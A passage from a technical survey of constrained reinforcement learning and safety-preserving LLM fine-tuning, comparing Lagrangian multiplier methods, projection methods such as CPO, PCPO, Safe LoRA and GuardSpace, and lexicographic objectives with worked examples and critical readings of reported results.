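| PPO with learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |

Learned multipliers worked much better than fixed weights, which gave overall scores between 0.445 and 0.623. Normalising first also helped, but no method met all three limits on the test scenes. The version that normalised first left the drivable area in 7.2 per cent of scenes, about seven times the permitted rate, and in 17 per cent of a harder set of synthetic scenes that began with the car in a poor position.

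The training curves help explain the difference between the two versions of Constrained GRPO. In the version that summed before normalising, the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below 99 per cent throughout. The model kept improving its progress along the route even though the weight on progress was close to zero. In groups where every plan stayed in the drivable area, normalisation would have scaled that small weight back up. In the version that normalised first, drivable-area compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. At around 2,500 steps, collisions became more common and the weight shifted to preventing them.

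In the third experiment, Girgis and colleagues trained language models of three sizes on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required correct answers in the right format. They set a lower correctness requirement for smaller models, because a requirement that a model can't meet could stall progress on the other constraints.

| Model size (parameters) | Correctness required | Normalise first | Sum first | PPO with learned multipliers |
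|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 71.2% | 64.0% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 80.2% | 75.1% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 88.7% | 73.1% | 89.1% |

The three right-hand columns show results on test problems. The researchers report that the models met every limit on the training problems, and they call the drop on test problems, which was 3.8 to 9.8 percentage points for their own method, a small shift. The drop looks larger as a violation rate, since the biggest model was allowed to get 5 per cent of problems wrong and got 11.3 per cent wrong. The models did better on the requirements to follow the format and give a whole-number answer. Both were set at 99 per cent, and test compliance was between 95.3 and 99.6 per cent.

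The multiplier can't correct this kind of shortfall, because it responds only to violations measured during training. A developer could check the constraint on held-out problems or require a margin below the limit, as the high-confidence method of Chittepu and colleagues does.

### Training the policy before each multiplier update

Safe RLHF and Constrained GRPO change the multiplier before the policy has fully adapted to its previous value, which can make the multiplier overshoot. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead train the policy for the current multiplier before changing it again.

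The delivery robot kept oscillating even when it responded optimally to each multiplier, because at λ = 1 every policy was equally good. The KL penalty used in language-model training removes such ties by making the best policy unique for each λ. That policy follows the exponential formula given earlier, with r − λc in place of the reward r, where c is the answer's cost, so it changes smoothly with λ.

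Suppose the robot's reference policy chooses between its two routes equally often, and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. The best share of short trips is then

p = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/0.1))

which equals the limit of 0.10 at λ ≈ 1.22. Earlier, a step size of 0.5 produced an endless ten-step cycle. With the KL penalty and the same step size, λ rises from 0 to 0.45, 0.90 and 1.22. By then p is 0.104, and it settles at 0.10. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, however. With β = 0.01, p responds so sharply to λ that the same step size makes the robot oscillate again.

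The formula also lets researchers calculate the right multiplier before training, using only answers sampled from the reference model. An earlier method, one-shot alignment, does this and then trains the language model once. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) relies on the same simplification, which reduces a search over all possible policies to a search for one number.

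The calculated multiplier is correct for an ideal policy that can set every answer's probability freely. A real language model can't do that, so the multiplier may be slightly wrong for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeatedly measure how far the current model is from meeting the constraint, adjust the multiplier, and train the model on the new combination of reward and cost.

Their theory bounds the error caused by the model's limited flexibility. Suppose the network can match any ideal policy's answer probabilities and its KL divergence from the reference model to within ν. The value of the dual problem is then within a constant times ν of the ideal optimum. The guarantee for the trained policy is weaker, since its reward and constraint values are only within a constant times √ν of the ideal policy's. Reducing ν from 0.04 to 0.01 would cut the first bound by three quarters but the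 second only by half.

These results imply that a flexible enough model can come close to the best feasible policy. They don't show how close any particular model comes, because ν is hard to measure and the constants grow with the multiplier. They also assume that training finds the best parameters for each multiplier. They don't show why repeating the procedure should help, since the bound for one-shot alignment also shrinks with √ν and has a smaller constant in one respect.

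The evidence for repetition is experimental. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the Alpaca model used in Safe RLHF and required its average safety score to improve by set targets, ranging from 3 to 9 points. One-shot alignment tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. The repeated method came closer to all of them and produced more helpful models at a given level of safety.

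They also fine-tuned a second model with 14 combinations of separate requirements for harmlessness and humour. The models generally met both requirements, but helpfulness gained less as the requirements tightened. It rose by 1.11 when both scores had to improve by 0.2 and by 0.78 when they had to improve by 0.5, but fell by 0.02 when they had to improve by 1.0.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues only partly trained the policy at each step. In the safety experiments, they started from the one-shot multiplier and made one pass through the training data per multiplier update. Each update also required 38,400 answers, 64 to each of 600 prompts.

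### Primal-dual direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It uses the KL formula in reverse, to get the reward from the policy. If a model is the best policy for some reward, then an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the reference model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when training compares two answers to the same prompt.

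This doesn't work directly for a constrained problem. People compare answers for helpfulness and for harmfulness, but nobody has compared them on helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness. Du and colleagues solve this in two stages. They first train a model with ordinary DPO on the helpfulness comparisons, which provides the reward difference between any two answers. They then train a second model on the harmfulness comparisons, using the relationship

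preference of the second model = reward difference − λ × cost difference

For example, suppose the helpfulness model favours a harmful answer by 0.3, the harmful answer's cost is 0.4 higher, and λ is 2. The second model should then favour the harmless answer by 0.5. During training the cost difference is unknown, so the method rearranges the equation and adjusts the second model until the costs it implies match people's judgements. The rearranged equation divides by λ, so λ has to stay above zero.

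In the full algorithm, people label new answers as safe or unsafe after each round of training, and the multiplier rises or falls accordingly. Du and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, apart from errors caused by limited data. The guarantee applies to a model chosen at random from all K, so it has the same drawback for deployment as the averaged policies discussed earlier.

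The versions they tested are simpler. One keeps λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2 and adjusts the multiplier for 20 steps, using an existing cost model in place of human labels. The multiplier rose from 2 because the cost was above the limit, then fell once the cost dropped below it. This is how a multiplier should respond, but 20 steps are too few to show whether it would have settled or begun to oscillate.

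Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version performed much better than the model it started from, but their tests of different limits raise doubts about how well it was controlled. Higher scores are better in the following table.

| Version | Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| Adaptive | 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| Adaptive | 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
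| Adaptive | 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |
| Fixed, λ = 3 | None | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness almost as much as raising it from 1.5 to 1.6, a change 20 times as large. Small differences in when the multiplier changed direction, or noise in such a short run, could produce this pattern. The model with λ fixed at 3 was far more harmless than any of the adaptive ones, and more helpful than all but the last. These figures, which come from the same test set and scoring models, are hard to reconcile with the reported advantage of adapting λ.

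### When the multiplier's learning rate is wrong

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *RedRFT* that multipliers can oscillate in language-model training. They used PPO to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model, with a limit of 0.1 on a measure of how much gibberish it produced. The standard multiplier update depended heavily on its learning rate, and a poor choice caused severe oscillation and unstable training.

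Their fix treats the multiplier as a prediction of whether the limit will be exceeded. Let y be 1 if the average cost is above the limit and 0 otherwise. The multiplier then moves to reduce the cross-entropy loss

−y·log(λ) − (1 − y)·log(1 − λ)

This update pushes λ towards 1 after a violation and towards 0 after compliance. The size of the violation doesn't affect the push, so one very bad batch can't move the multiplier far. In their tests with three random seeds, the multiplier was steadier and the model produced less gibberish.

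However, the new rule can change the final policy. For a given policy, the loss is lowest when λ equals the share of batches that exceed the limit. If the task needs λ = 0.5, half of the batches will exceed the limit, which roughly corresponds to a policy exactly on the boundary. If it needs λ = 0.9, nine batches in ten must exceed the limit. With batches of 256 answers, a cost of 0 or 1 per answer and a limit of 0.10, the true violation rate would then be about 0.13. The rule cannot handle a task that needs a multiplier above 1 unless the developer rescales the reward or the cost. It therefore makes the learning rate less critical but the scale of the reward more important.

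### What each method needs

The methods differ in how many models a developer has to train and in how they find the multiplier.

| Method | Models to train | Training stages | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward model, cost model, language model | Scoring models, then reinforcement learning | Learned |
| Constrained RLHF | Language model and any learned reward models | Runs to find the thresholds, then constrained training; the adaptive version combines them | Learned |
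| Constrained GRPO | Language model only, if software can score the answers | One | Learned |
| Iterative dual alignment (Zhang) | Reward model, cost model, language model | Scoring models, then repeated fine-tuning | Calculated, then adjusted |
| Primal-dual DPO, fixed | Helpfulness model, final language model | Two | Chosen in advance |
| Primal-dual DPO, adaptive | The same two, plus an existing cost model | Three | Starts at 2, then learned |

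Training fewer models saves memory. Du and colleagues trained the fixed version of primal-dual DPO on a single 96-gigabyte processor, while Safe RLHF used eight with 80 gigabytes each. But the final Safe RLHF model scored better on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The adaptive version of primal-dual DPO needed four processors, so it saved less memory.

Du and colleagues criticise an earlier two-model method, stepwise alignment, for requiring the right multiplier in advance. The fixed-λ version of their own method has the same requirement in practice, since a developer has to train it with several values of λ and compare the results. Constrained GRPO avoids this, but it works best where software can check each constraint. For harmfulness, it would need a cost model or classifier, as Safe RLHF does.

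The rule that updates the multiplier is a separate choice. A developer could use the optimistic update that Li and colleagues tested in Safe RLHF without training additional models, or replace the multiplier with a fixed rectified penalty, as Pandit and colleagues did.

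## Projection and constrained steps

Penalties and multipliers discourage constraint violations by making them less rewarding. With projection, training instead optimizes for reward, and a separate calculation moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. Developers can project the direction of a parameter update, the policy that results from an update, or an action before the system carries it out.

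### Actions, gradients and policies

An action filter checks each proposed action and changes it if it would be unsafe. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter for an F-16 jet that adjusts commands from sources such as the pilot. The filter needs a model of how the aircraft moves, a function that is non-negative only in safe states, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It uses these to compute the region in which the aircraft can always return safely to normal flight, and monitors how close the aircraft is to the edge of that region.

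A filter can enforce a limit at every step, but it doesn't change the policy. Suppose the delivery robot's policy always chooses the short route through the restricted zone, and a filter allows one such trip in ten. The robot meets its limit of 0.10 exactly, but without the filter it would cross the zone on every trip.

Gradient projection changes what the policy learns. Let g be the gradient of the reward, which is the direction in parameter space that raises reward fastest, and let b be the gradient of the cost. If g·b is positive, a step along g also raises the cost. Removing the conflicting part gives

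g′ = g − (g·b / ‖b‖²) b

For example, if the reward gradient is g = (3, 1) and the cost gradient is b = (1, 1), then g·b = 4 and ‖b‖² = 2, so the projected gradient is g′ = (3, 1) − (4/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1). A step of 0.1g would raise reward by about 1.0 and cost by about 0.4, while a step of 0.1g′ would raise reward by 0.2 and leave the cost unchanged.

The factor of 2 in this calculation acts as a Lagrange multiplier. Projection recalculates it from the current gradients at each step, which avoids the lag that makes a learned multiplier overshoot.

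A step that keeps the cost constant can't bring a policy that is over the limit back within it. For the delivery robot, g and b are both 1, so g′ is zero and a robot that starts at p = 0.5 stays there, above the limit of 0.10. The step therefore has to account for the distance from the limit. Policy projection does this by taking the reward step first and then moving to the nearest feasible policy, which for the robot means clipping p to 0.10 whenever it goes higher.

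### Constrained Policy Optimization

A neural network's feasible policies form a complicated region that nobody can write down, so training has to approximate it. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced what they described as the first general-purpose method of this kind to guarantee that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraints. The method is known as CPO. At each update, it looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

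maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

Here c is the current excess, J_C − d, which is negative if the policy is within the limit. The first condition is the linearised constraint, which approximates the new cost as a linear function of the parameter change. The second defines the trust region, the set of changes small enough for that approximation to be useful. The matrix H measures how strongly each parameter change affects the policy's action probabilities, so the second condition approximately limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies to δ.

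CPO calculates the multiplier exactly for each of these small problems. The forecasts are approximate, so it then shortens the step if necessary until estimates from the latest batch satisfy both conditions.

Sometimes a policy is so far over the cost limit that no update inside the trust region would bring it back under. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and makes the update in that region that reduces the cost most, according to a linear approximation.

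Achiam and colleagues also bounded how far a single update can exceed the limit. If the update satisfies the forecast constraint and the trust region, then

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the excess can be as large as 1,400ε, so even ε = 0.01 would allow an excess of 14. The bound describes the worst case, and it doesn't cover recovery steps or errors in the measured costs.

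Subtracting the worst-case error from the limit before each update would guarantee feasibility, but when γ is close to 1, that error is so large that the policy would hardly move. Achiam and colleagues therefore used the trust region, which permits larger steps but gives a weaker guarantee.

### Projecting after the reward step

Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each policy update into two steps. Their method, PCPO, first takes the step that most improves reward within the trust region, ignoring the constraint. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the linearised constraint, measuring distance either between parameters or by KL divergence. The same projection handles feasible and infeasible policies, so PCPO needs no separate recovery step.

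A two-parameter example shows how the methods differ. Let g = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the constraint, and let the trust region be a circle of radius 1.

| Starting cost | Method | Step | Change in reward | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | CPO | (0.20, 0.98) | +0.75 | At the limit |
| 0.2 below the limit | PCPO | (0.20, 0.60) | +0.52 | At the limit |
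| 1.5 above the limit | CPO | (−1.00, 0) | −0.80 | 0.5 above |
| 1.5 above the limit | PCPO | (−1.50, 0.60) | −0.84 | At the limit |

Starting from the feasible policy, CPO gains more than PCPO because it accounts for reward and cost together and uses the whole trust region. In PCPO, the projection cancels part of the reward step. *CSPO* describes this as the drawback of a simpler update, since PCPO enforces feasibility only after the reward step.

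Starting from the infeasible policy, PCPO reaches the limit in one step, but only by leaving the trust region. The linear forecast is less reliable that far from the starting policy, so Yang and colleagues proved a looser bound for policies that start over the limit, and it grows with the size of the starting violation.

### What noise does to a projected policy

With exact costs, projection solves the delivery robot's problem. Suppose each reward step raises p by 0.04. A robot that starts at p = 0.02 moves to 0.06 and then to 0.10, and clipping cancels every step after that. The robot stays at the best feasible policy without oscillating, and any other step size would lead to the same policy.

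In real training, the cost has to be estimated from a sample of trips. When the true p is 0.10, a batch of 100 trips contains 11 or more short ones about 42 per cent of the time, and the projection then lowers p to correct a violation that doesn't exist. About 45 per cent of the time, the batch contains nine or fewer short trips, so there appears to be slack and the next reward step can take the robot over the limit.

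If the reward steps are large, the projection alone determines the next p. A batch with 13 short trips moves p to 0.07, and one with seven moves it to 0.13. If a reward step can raise p by at most 0.01, the batch with seven short trips moves p only to 0.11, but the batch with 13 still moves it to 0.07. Small reward steps therefore tend to leave p somewhat below the limit.

A safety margin makes violations rarer. If the projection's target is 0.07 and reward steps are large, a robot at 0.07 will exceed 0.10 at the next update only if three or fewer of its 100 trips are short, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. The margin lowers reward by 0.03 per trip. Measuring more trips per update would allow a smaller margin.

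### Linearisation error and safety margins

A straight-line forecast can be wrong even with exact measurements. Suppose the robot computes p from one parameter, θ, as 1/(1 + e^−θ), and starts at p = 0.05. The slope there is 0.0475, so a straight-line forecast puts p at 0.10 after θ rises by 1.05. But the curve steepens as θ rises, so p reaches 0.131.

A trust region reduces this error. If each update can change θ by at most 0.25, the robot reaches 0.1003 after three updates, and the next correction removes nearly all of the remaining excess. *LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) shows more generally that if an update satisfies the linearised constraint, its true cost exceeds the limit by at most Lδ, where L bounds the curvature of the cost. Halving δ halves this bound but requires more updates.

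Achiam and colleagues built a margin into the cost by adding, at each step, the predicted probability that the system would enter an unsafe state within a fixed time. They retrained the model that made this prediction after every update. The policy therefore incurred some cost as it approached a hazard, before it violated the constraint. In their experiments, this margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. The margin's size depends on the learned model, so a developer still has to check the original cost.

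### Several constraints at once

PCPO can handle several constraints by projecting onto them one after another, but the result depends on the order. Suppose the reward step is (1, 1), the first constraint requires the first coordinate to be zero or less, and the second requires 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second to be zero or less. Projecting onto the first constraint and then the second gives (−0.48, 0.36), while the reverse order gives (0, −0.12). Both results are feasible, but if the reward gradient is also (1, 1), both lower the reward by 0.12. The feasible point nearest to the original step is (0, 0), which leaves the reward unchanged.

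LOCU, Lim and Yoo's method, considers the constraints together. It has four stages:

1. Calculate the reward and cost gradients, adjusted for how strongly each parameter affects the policy.
2. Set aside constraints that no step inside the trust region could violate, and those whose gradients are close to zero.
3. Group gradients that are nearly parallel, and use one from each group to build a set of perpendicular directions.
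4. Find the best step along those directions that satisfies all the remaining constraints, including those not chosen to represent their group.

The third stage uses symmetric orthogonalization, a technique from quantum chemistry. The more familiar Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps the first direction and adjusts each later one to be perpendicular to those before it. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, Gram–Schmidt turns the second by 30 degrees. The symmetric method turns each by 15 degrees, so its result doesn't depend on the order of the constraints.

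When a policy is infeasible, LOCU searches for a step that the linear forecasts predict will reduce every cost that is over its limit without pushing any other cost over its own. Like CPO, it is not guaranteed to reach the best policy overall.

The new directions matter because nearly parallel gradients make the calculation ill-conditioned, so small errors in the gradients can cause large errors in the step. On a simulated two-legged robot with six constraints, Lim and Yoo gave the full problem to a standard solver. It flagged only 2 of about 24,900 updates as inaccurate, yet the robot still recovered poorly from violations. The same solver came much closer to LOCU's results when it used LOCU's directions, which suggests the directions account for much of the improvement.

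When Lim and Yoo added noise to the robot's observations, the symmetric method generally did better than Gram–Schmidt with random or reversed orderings of the constraints, but worse than Gram–Schmidt with the original ordering. The original ordering put the loosest constraints last, so most of the accumulated error fell where it did least harm. A developer who already knows which constraints matter most might therefore prefer Gram–Schmidt with a good fixed order.

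Lim and Yoo also tested PID multipliers on a task with coupled constraints. A simulated ball had to follow a circle while staying inside a boundary and between a minimum and maximum speed. They tried 30 combinations of the three gains, with five seeds each, using a version that reduces conflicts between the cost gradients. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs relatively steady near their limits.

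The robustness that Stooke and colleagues found with a single constraint may weaken when constraints interact. The test supports this only partly, because the two studies used different tasks. Each plotted curve also averages all runs that share one gain, which could hide a good combination of gains among bad ones.

### Projecting language-model updates

Fine-tuning a language model for a new task can weaken its refusal of harmful requests, even when the training examples are harmless. Several methods try to prevent this by keeping the weight changes away from whatever produces the refusals. These methods usually have no cost limit and try to preserve the original model's behaviour, so they also preserve its faults. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies gradient projection to the reverse problem, in which safety training reduces a model's general ability.

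Most of these methods build on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected weight matrices. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, projected these corrections after fine-tuning, using only the published weights of two models:

1. For each layer, subtract the weights of the base model, which only predicts text, from those of the chat model. Call the difference V.
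2. Multiply the LoRA correction by VVᵀ/‖V‖, which emphasises the directions in which the two models differ most.
3. Compare the result with the original correction. If their similarity is below a threshold, use the result instead.

Strictly speaking, the second step isn't a projection, because it also rescales each direction. Hsu and colleagues tested an exact projection too, but it took about 250 times as long to compute and gave slightly worse results.

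The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. All the test requests were harmful, so a lower percentage of answers without a refusal is better. Task scores are out of 10 for general conversation and out of 100 for summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Method | Answers without a refusal | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 95.8% | 4.5 out of 10 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 3.0% | 6.3 out of 10 |
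| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 45.5% | 50.7 out of 100 |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 49.8 out of 100 |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | LoRA | 86.7% | 5.1 out of 10 |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | Safe LoRA | 6.7% | 5.6 out of 10 |

The summary task is the most informative, because the model had something useful to learn. It scored 34 before fine-tuning, so Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the improvement while changing the corrections in only seven layers. With purely harmful data, Safe LoRA changed every correction and the model ended up almost identical to the original on both measures, so discarding the fine-tuning would have had the same effect.

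Safe LoRA's user must also choose how many layers to change. Changing about 11 per cent was enough for Llama-2, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed about 35 per cent. On the summary task, Safe LoRA halved the rate at which Llama-3 answered without refusing, from 20.6 to 10.3 per cent, a smaller improvement than for Llama-2.

### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

GuardSpace, a later method, restricts the update throughout fine-tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, ran harmful prompts through a model and recorded the inputs to each layer. They then built a projector that removes the directions these inputs use, so the learned correction acts only on the remaining directions, called the null space.

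For example, if every recorded input to a layer points along (1, 0), the projector deletes the first coordinate, so the correction has no effect on those inputs. An input of (0.6, 0.8) from an ordinary prompt becomes (0, 0.8), so the model can still learn from it. If the correction leaves one layer's output unchanged for a recorded prompt, the next layer receives its original input, so the protection carries through the network.

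This protection is exact only for the recorded prompts. A new harmful prompt may involve other directions, but recording more prompts leaves fewer directions for learning. GuardSpace adds a second safeguard by freezing the parts of each weight matrix that respond most strongly to harmful prompts and starting the correction from the parts that respond least.

After training on the GSM8K mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 3.6 per cent with GuardSpace and 14.4 per cent with AsFT, which penalises updates along directions linked to harm. Its accuracy was 28.0 per cent with GuardSpace and 26.0 per cent with AsFT. Averaged over this task and two text-classification tasks, the harmful score was 2.4 per cent with GuardSpace and 8.1 per cent with AsFT, and accuracy was 69.8 and 67.9 per cent respectively.

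Another method, from *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), protects a set of directions, called the safety subspace, in guard models, which classify text as harmful or benign. It derives the subspace largely from the difference between a model's average internal activity on the two kinds of text, and keeps it fixed during fine-tuning. The subspace could become outdated if fine-tuning changes how the model represents harmful text.

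### Whether safety occupies its own directions

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that Safe LoRA assumes a well-structured weight space, in which subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's isolates something related to safety. But the chat model also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the difference includes those changes too.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five open models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used the same weight difference as Safe LoRA, and another obtained by training the base models only on safe answers. They then fine-tuned models on mathematics problems or harmful answers.

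Harmful fine-tuning and fine-tuning on mathematics changed the directions in these differences by about the same proportion, which suggests that the directions are not specific to safety. Keeping only the part of an update along the strongest directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harm. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

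The researchers also trained on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then tried to keep only the useful part of the training's effect. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this training raised mathematics accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Keeping only the strongest half of the alignment directions gave an accuracy of 75 per cent and a harmfulness score of 1.60, so the projection lost most of the gain in accuracy but kept almost half of the added harm.

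A smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 62 per cent of the gain and 41 per cent of the added harm. Random directions kept 38 per cent of the gain and 21 per cent of the harm, so choosing directions by alignment gave no clear advantage. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with fine-tuning on mathematics than with the alignment difference, and that harmful and useful prompts produced overlapping activity inside the models.

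These results are strong evidence against a subspace that contains safety and nothing else. They don't rule out useful projections, because a method may need only enough unprotected directions to learn a particular task. The results of GuardSpace, which uses the inputs from harmful prompts instead of a difference in weights, are consistent with this. But the overlap suggests that protecting the directions for a larger set of harmful prompts will eventually interfere with useful learning, especially on tasks that resemble those prompts.

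The benefit is also hard to measure. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, which is designed to preserve a model's internal response to safety prompts, were tested with different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges. The two methods' published scores therefore can't show which is better.

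Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, safety ended close to its original level without projection. A method could therefore appear to preserve safety mainly because of when the researchers stopped training.

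They also found that models trained to give one-letter or one-word answers often answered harmful questions with a single letter or word too. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe, although they showed a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. The same problem could affect tests of GuardSpace, since two of its three main tasks also require very short answers.

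## Lexicographic objectives

A lexicographic objective ranks policies the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Constraint satisfaction comes first, and reward matters only among policies that satisfy the constraints equally well, or well enough. The developer chooses an order of priority instead of a penalty coefficient.

In a strict lexicographic order, reward matters only if costs are exactly equal. The delivery robot's cost is p, the share of trips through the restricted zone, and p = 0 alone has the lowest cost, so the robot always takes the long route and gets no reward. A thresholded order treats every cost up to a chosen level as equally good. With a threshold of 0.10, all values of p up to 0.10 tie on cost, and p = 0.10 has the highest reward. This is also the solution of the constrained problem.

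Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can allow some slack relative to the best achievable cost. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) uses a journey to illustrate the difference. A threshold requires arrival within 30 minutes, while slack allows a trip up to 20 per cent slower than the fastest possible. The two rules agree for the delivery robot because its lowest possible cost is zero. They would differ if the robot sometimes strayed into the zone even on the long route. The table shows the resulting share of short trips.

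| Cost of the long route | Strict order | Threshold of 0.10 | Slack of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

In the last row, no policy can meet a limit of 0.10, so the constrained problem has no solution. The thresholded order still has a best policy, the one with the lowest cost.

### Ties, noise and tolerance

Costs that vary continuously almost never tie, so a strict order rarely uses reward to choose between options. Noise makes this worse by hiding true ties. Suppose two routes have the same true cost of 0.05, but one earns twice the reward. If tests of 1,000 trips put their costs at 0.048 and 0.053, a strict order selects the first route regardless of reward. Over many such tests, it would select the more rewarding route only about half the time.

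A tolerance solves this by treating costs within a set distance of each other as tied. It has to be larger than the noise but smaller than any difference in cost that matters.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a tolerance, τ, into a method based on action values. An action's value is the expected total reward from taking it and then following the policy. The method learns a separate value for each objective, with cost counted as negative reward, and chooses an action as follows:

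1. Start with every action available in the current state.
2. Find the best value for the top-priority objective, and discard actions that fall short of it by more than τ.
3. Do the same for each lower objective, using only the remaining actions.
4. Choose at random among the actions that are left.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof requires τ to be smaller than the smallest real difference between two actions' values. They concede that a developer generally can't know this difference in advance.

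They also proved a weaker guarantee for any tolerance τ. The top objective eventually falls short of its best value by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound divides by 1 − γ because the policy can give up τ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per action allows a total loss of up to 1. The second objective has the same guarantee, but the third and lower ones have none.

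Filtering actions also can't produce the mixture of routes that the delivery robot needs, p = 0.10, at any tolerance. A tolerance below 1 on cost removes the short route and gives p = 0. A larger tolerance keeps the short route, and filtering on reward then gives p = 1 if the tolerance on reward is small enough.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on systems that follow norms, describes a similar filter with fixed thresholds. The filter keeps every action whose value reaches the threshold, or only the best actions if none does. The thesis calls this version more controversial than a strict order because the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

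### A chain of constrained problems

The second method of Skalse and colleagues uses policy gradients. It first minimises cost, then maximises reward while keeping cost within τ of the level reached in the first stage. A third objective would add another stage with two constraints, and so on. Each stage is a constrained problem with ordinary Lagrange multipliers, except that the limits come from training rather than from the developer.

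The method doesn't wait for one stage to finish before starting the next. It runs them together, with a higher learning rate for higher-priority objectives. With two objectives, the relative weight on cost is

β₁/β₂ + λ

where β₁ and β₂ are the learning rates for cost and reward, and λ is the multiplier. The convergence proof requires β₂ to become negligible compared with β₁, so the weight on cost keeps growing even if λ is zero.

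The method therefore uses the multiplier's update rule but does not share all of its behaviour. The delivery robot cycled endlessly because the weight on cost kept crossing 1. Here the weight eventually stays above 1 whatever the multiplier does, and the robot settles at p = 0. Reward can still influence the policy where changing the policy does not affect cost. In a real training run, however, the ratio of learning rates is finite, and the policy could still overshoot if the multiplier lags behind it.

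### Comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared their methods with three constrained ones on three simulated tasks, running each method ten times per task. RCPO limits the expected cost, AproPO keeps average reward and cost within chosen ranges, and VaR_AC limits the probability of exceeding a given cost.

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** Leaving a safe region incurred a cost, and the constrained methods had a cost limit of 10. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, the value-based lexicographic method earned the most reward and the two policy-gradient versions the least.
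- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** The limit was 5, and the system moved in a random direction 10 per cent of the time. The value-based method was the safest but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.
- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method had about as many collisions as a system acting at random. One of the policy-gradient versions and RCPO earned the most reward.

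Skalse and colleagues conclude that their lexicographic methods generally compare favourably with the constrained ones, but the methods were solving different problems. The constrained methods could incur some cost, while the lexicographic ones had to minimise it. They attribute the low reward of the policy-gradient versions in the cart task to minimising cost more aggressively. But they also note that some policies in that task earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region, so at least part of the shortfall came from imperfect training.

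The paper describes the methods as failing gracefully in the junction experiment, because they still improved the second objective when the first proved too hard. This could be a serious drawback when the first objective is a safety requirement, since a car that can't learn to avoid collisions would still learn to reach its destination. The constrained methods failed in the same way, so a developer using either kind of method needs to check the final cost.

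### Why a tolerance breaks the Bellman equation

Value-based reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation, under which an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This assumes the policy will take that best action. A lexicographic policy with a tolerance may instead take an acceptable but suboptimal action, and may do so at every later step.

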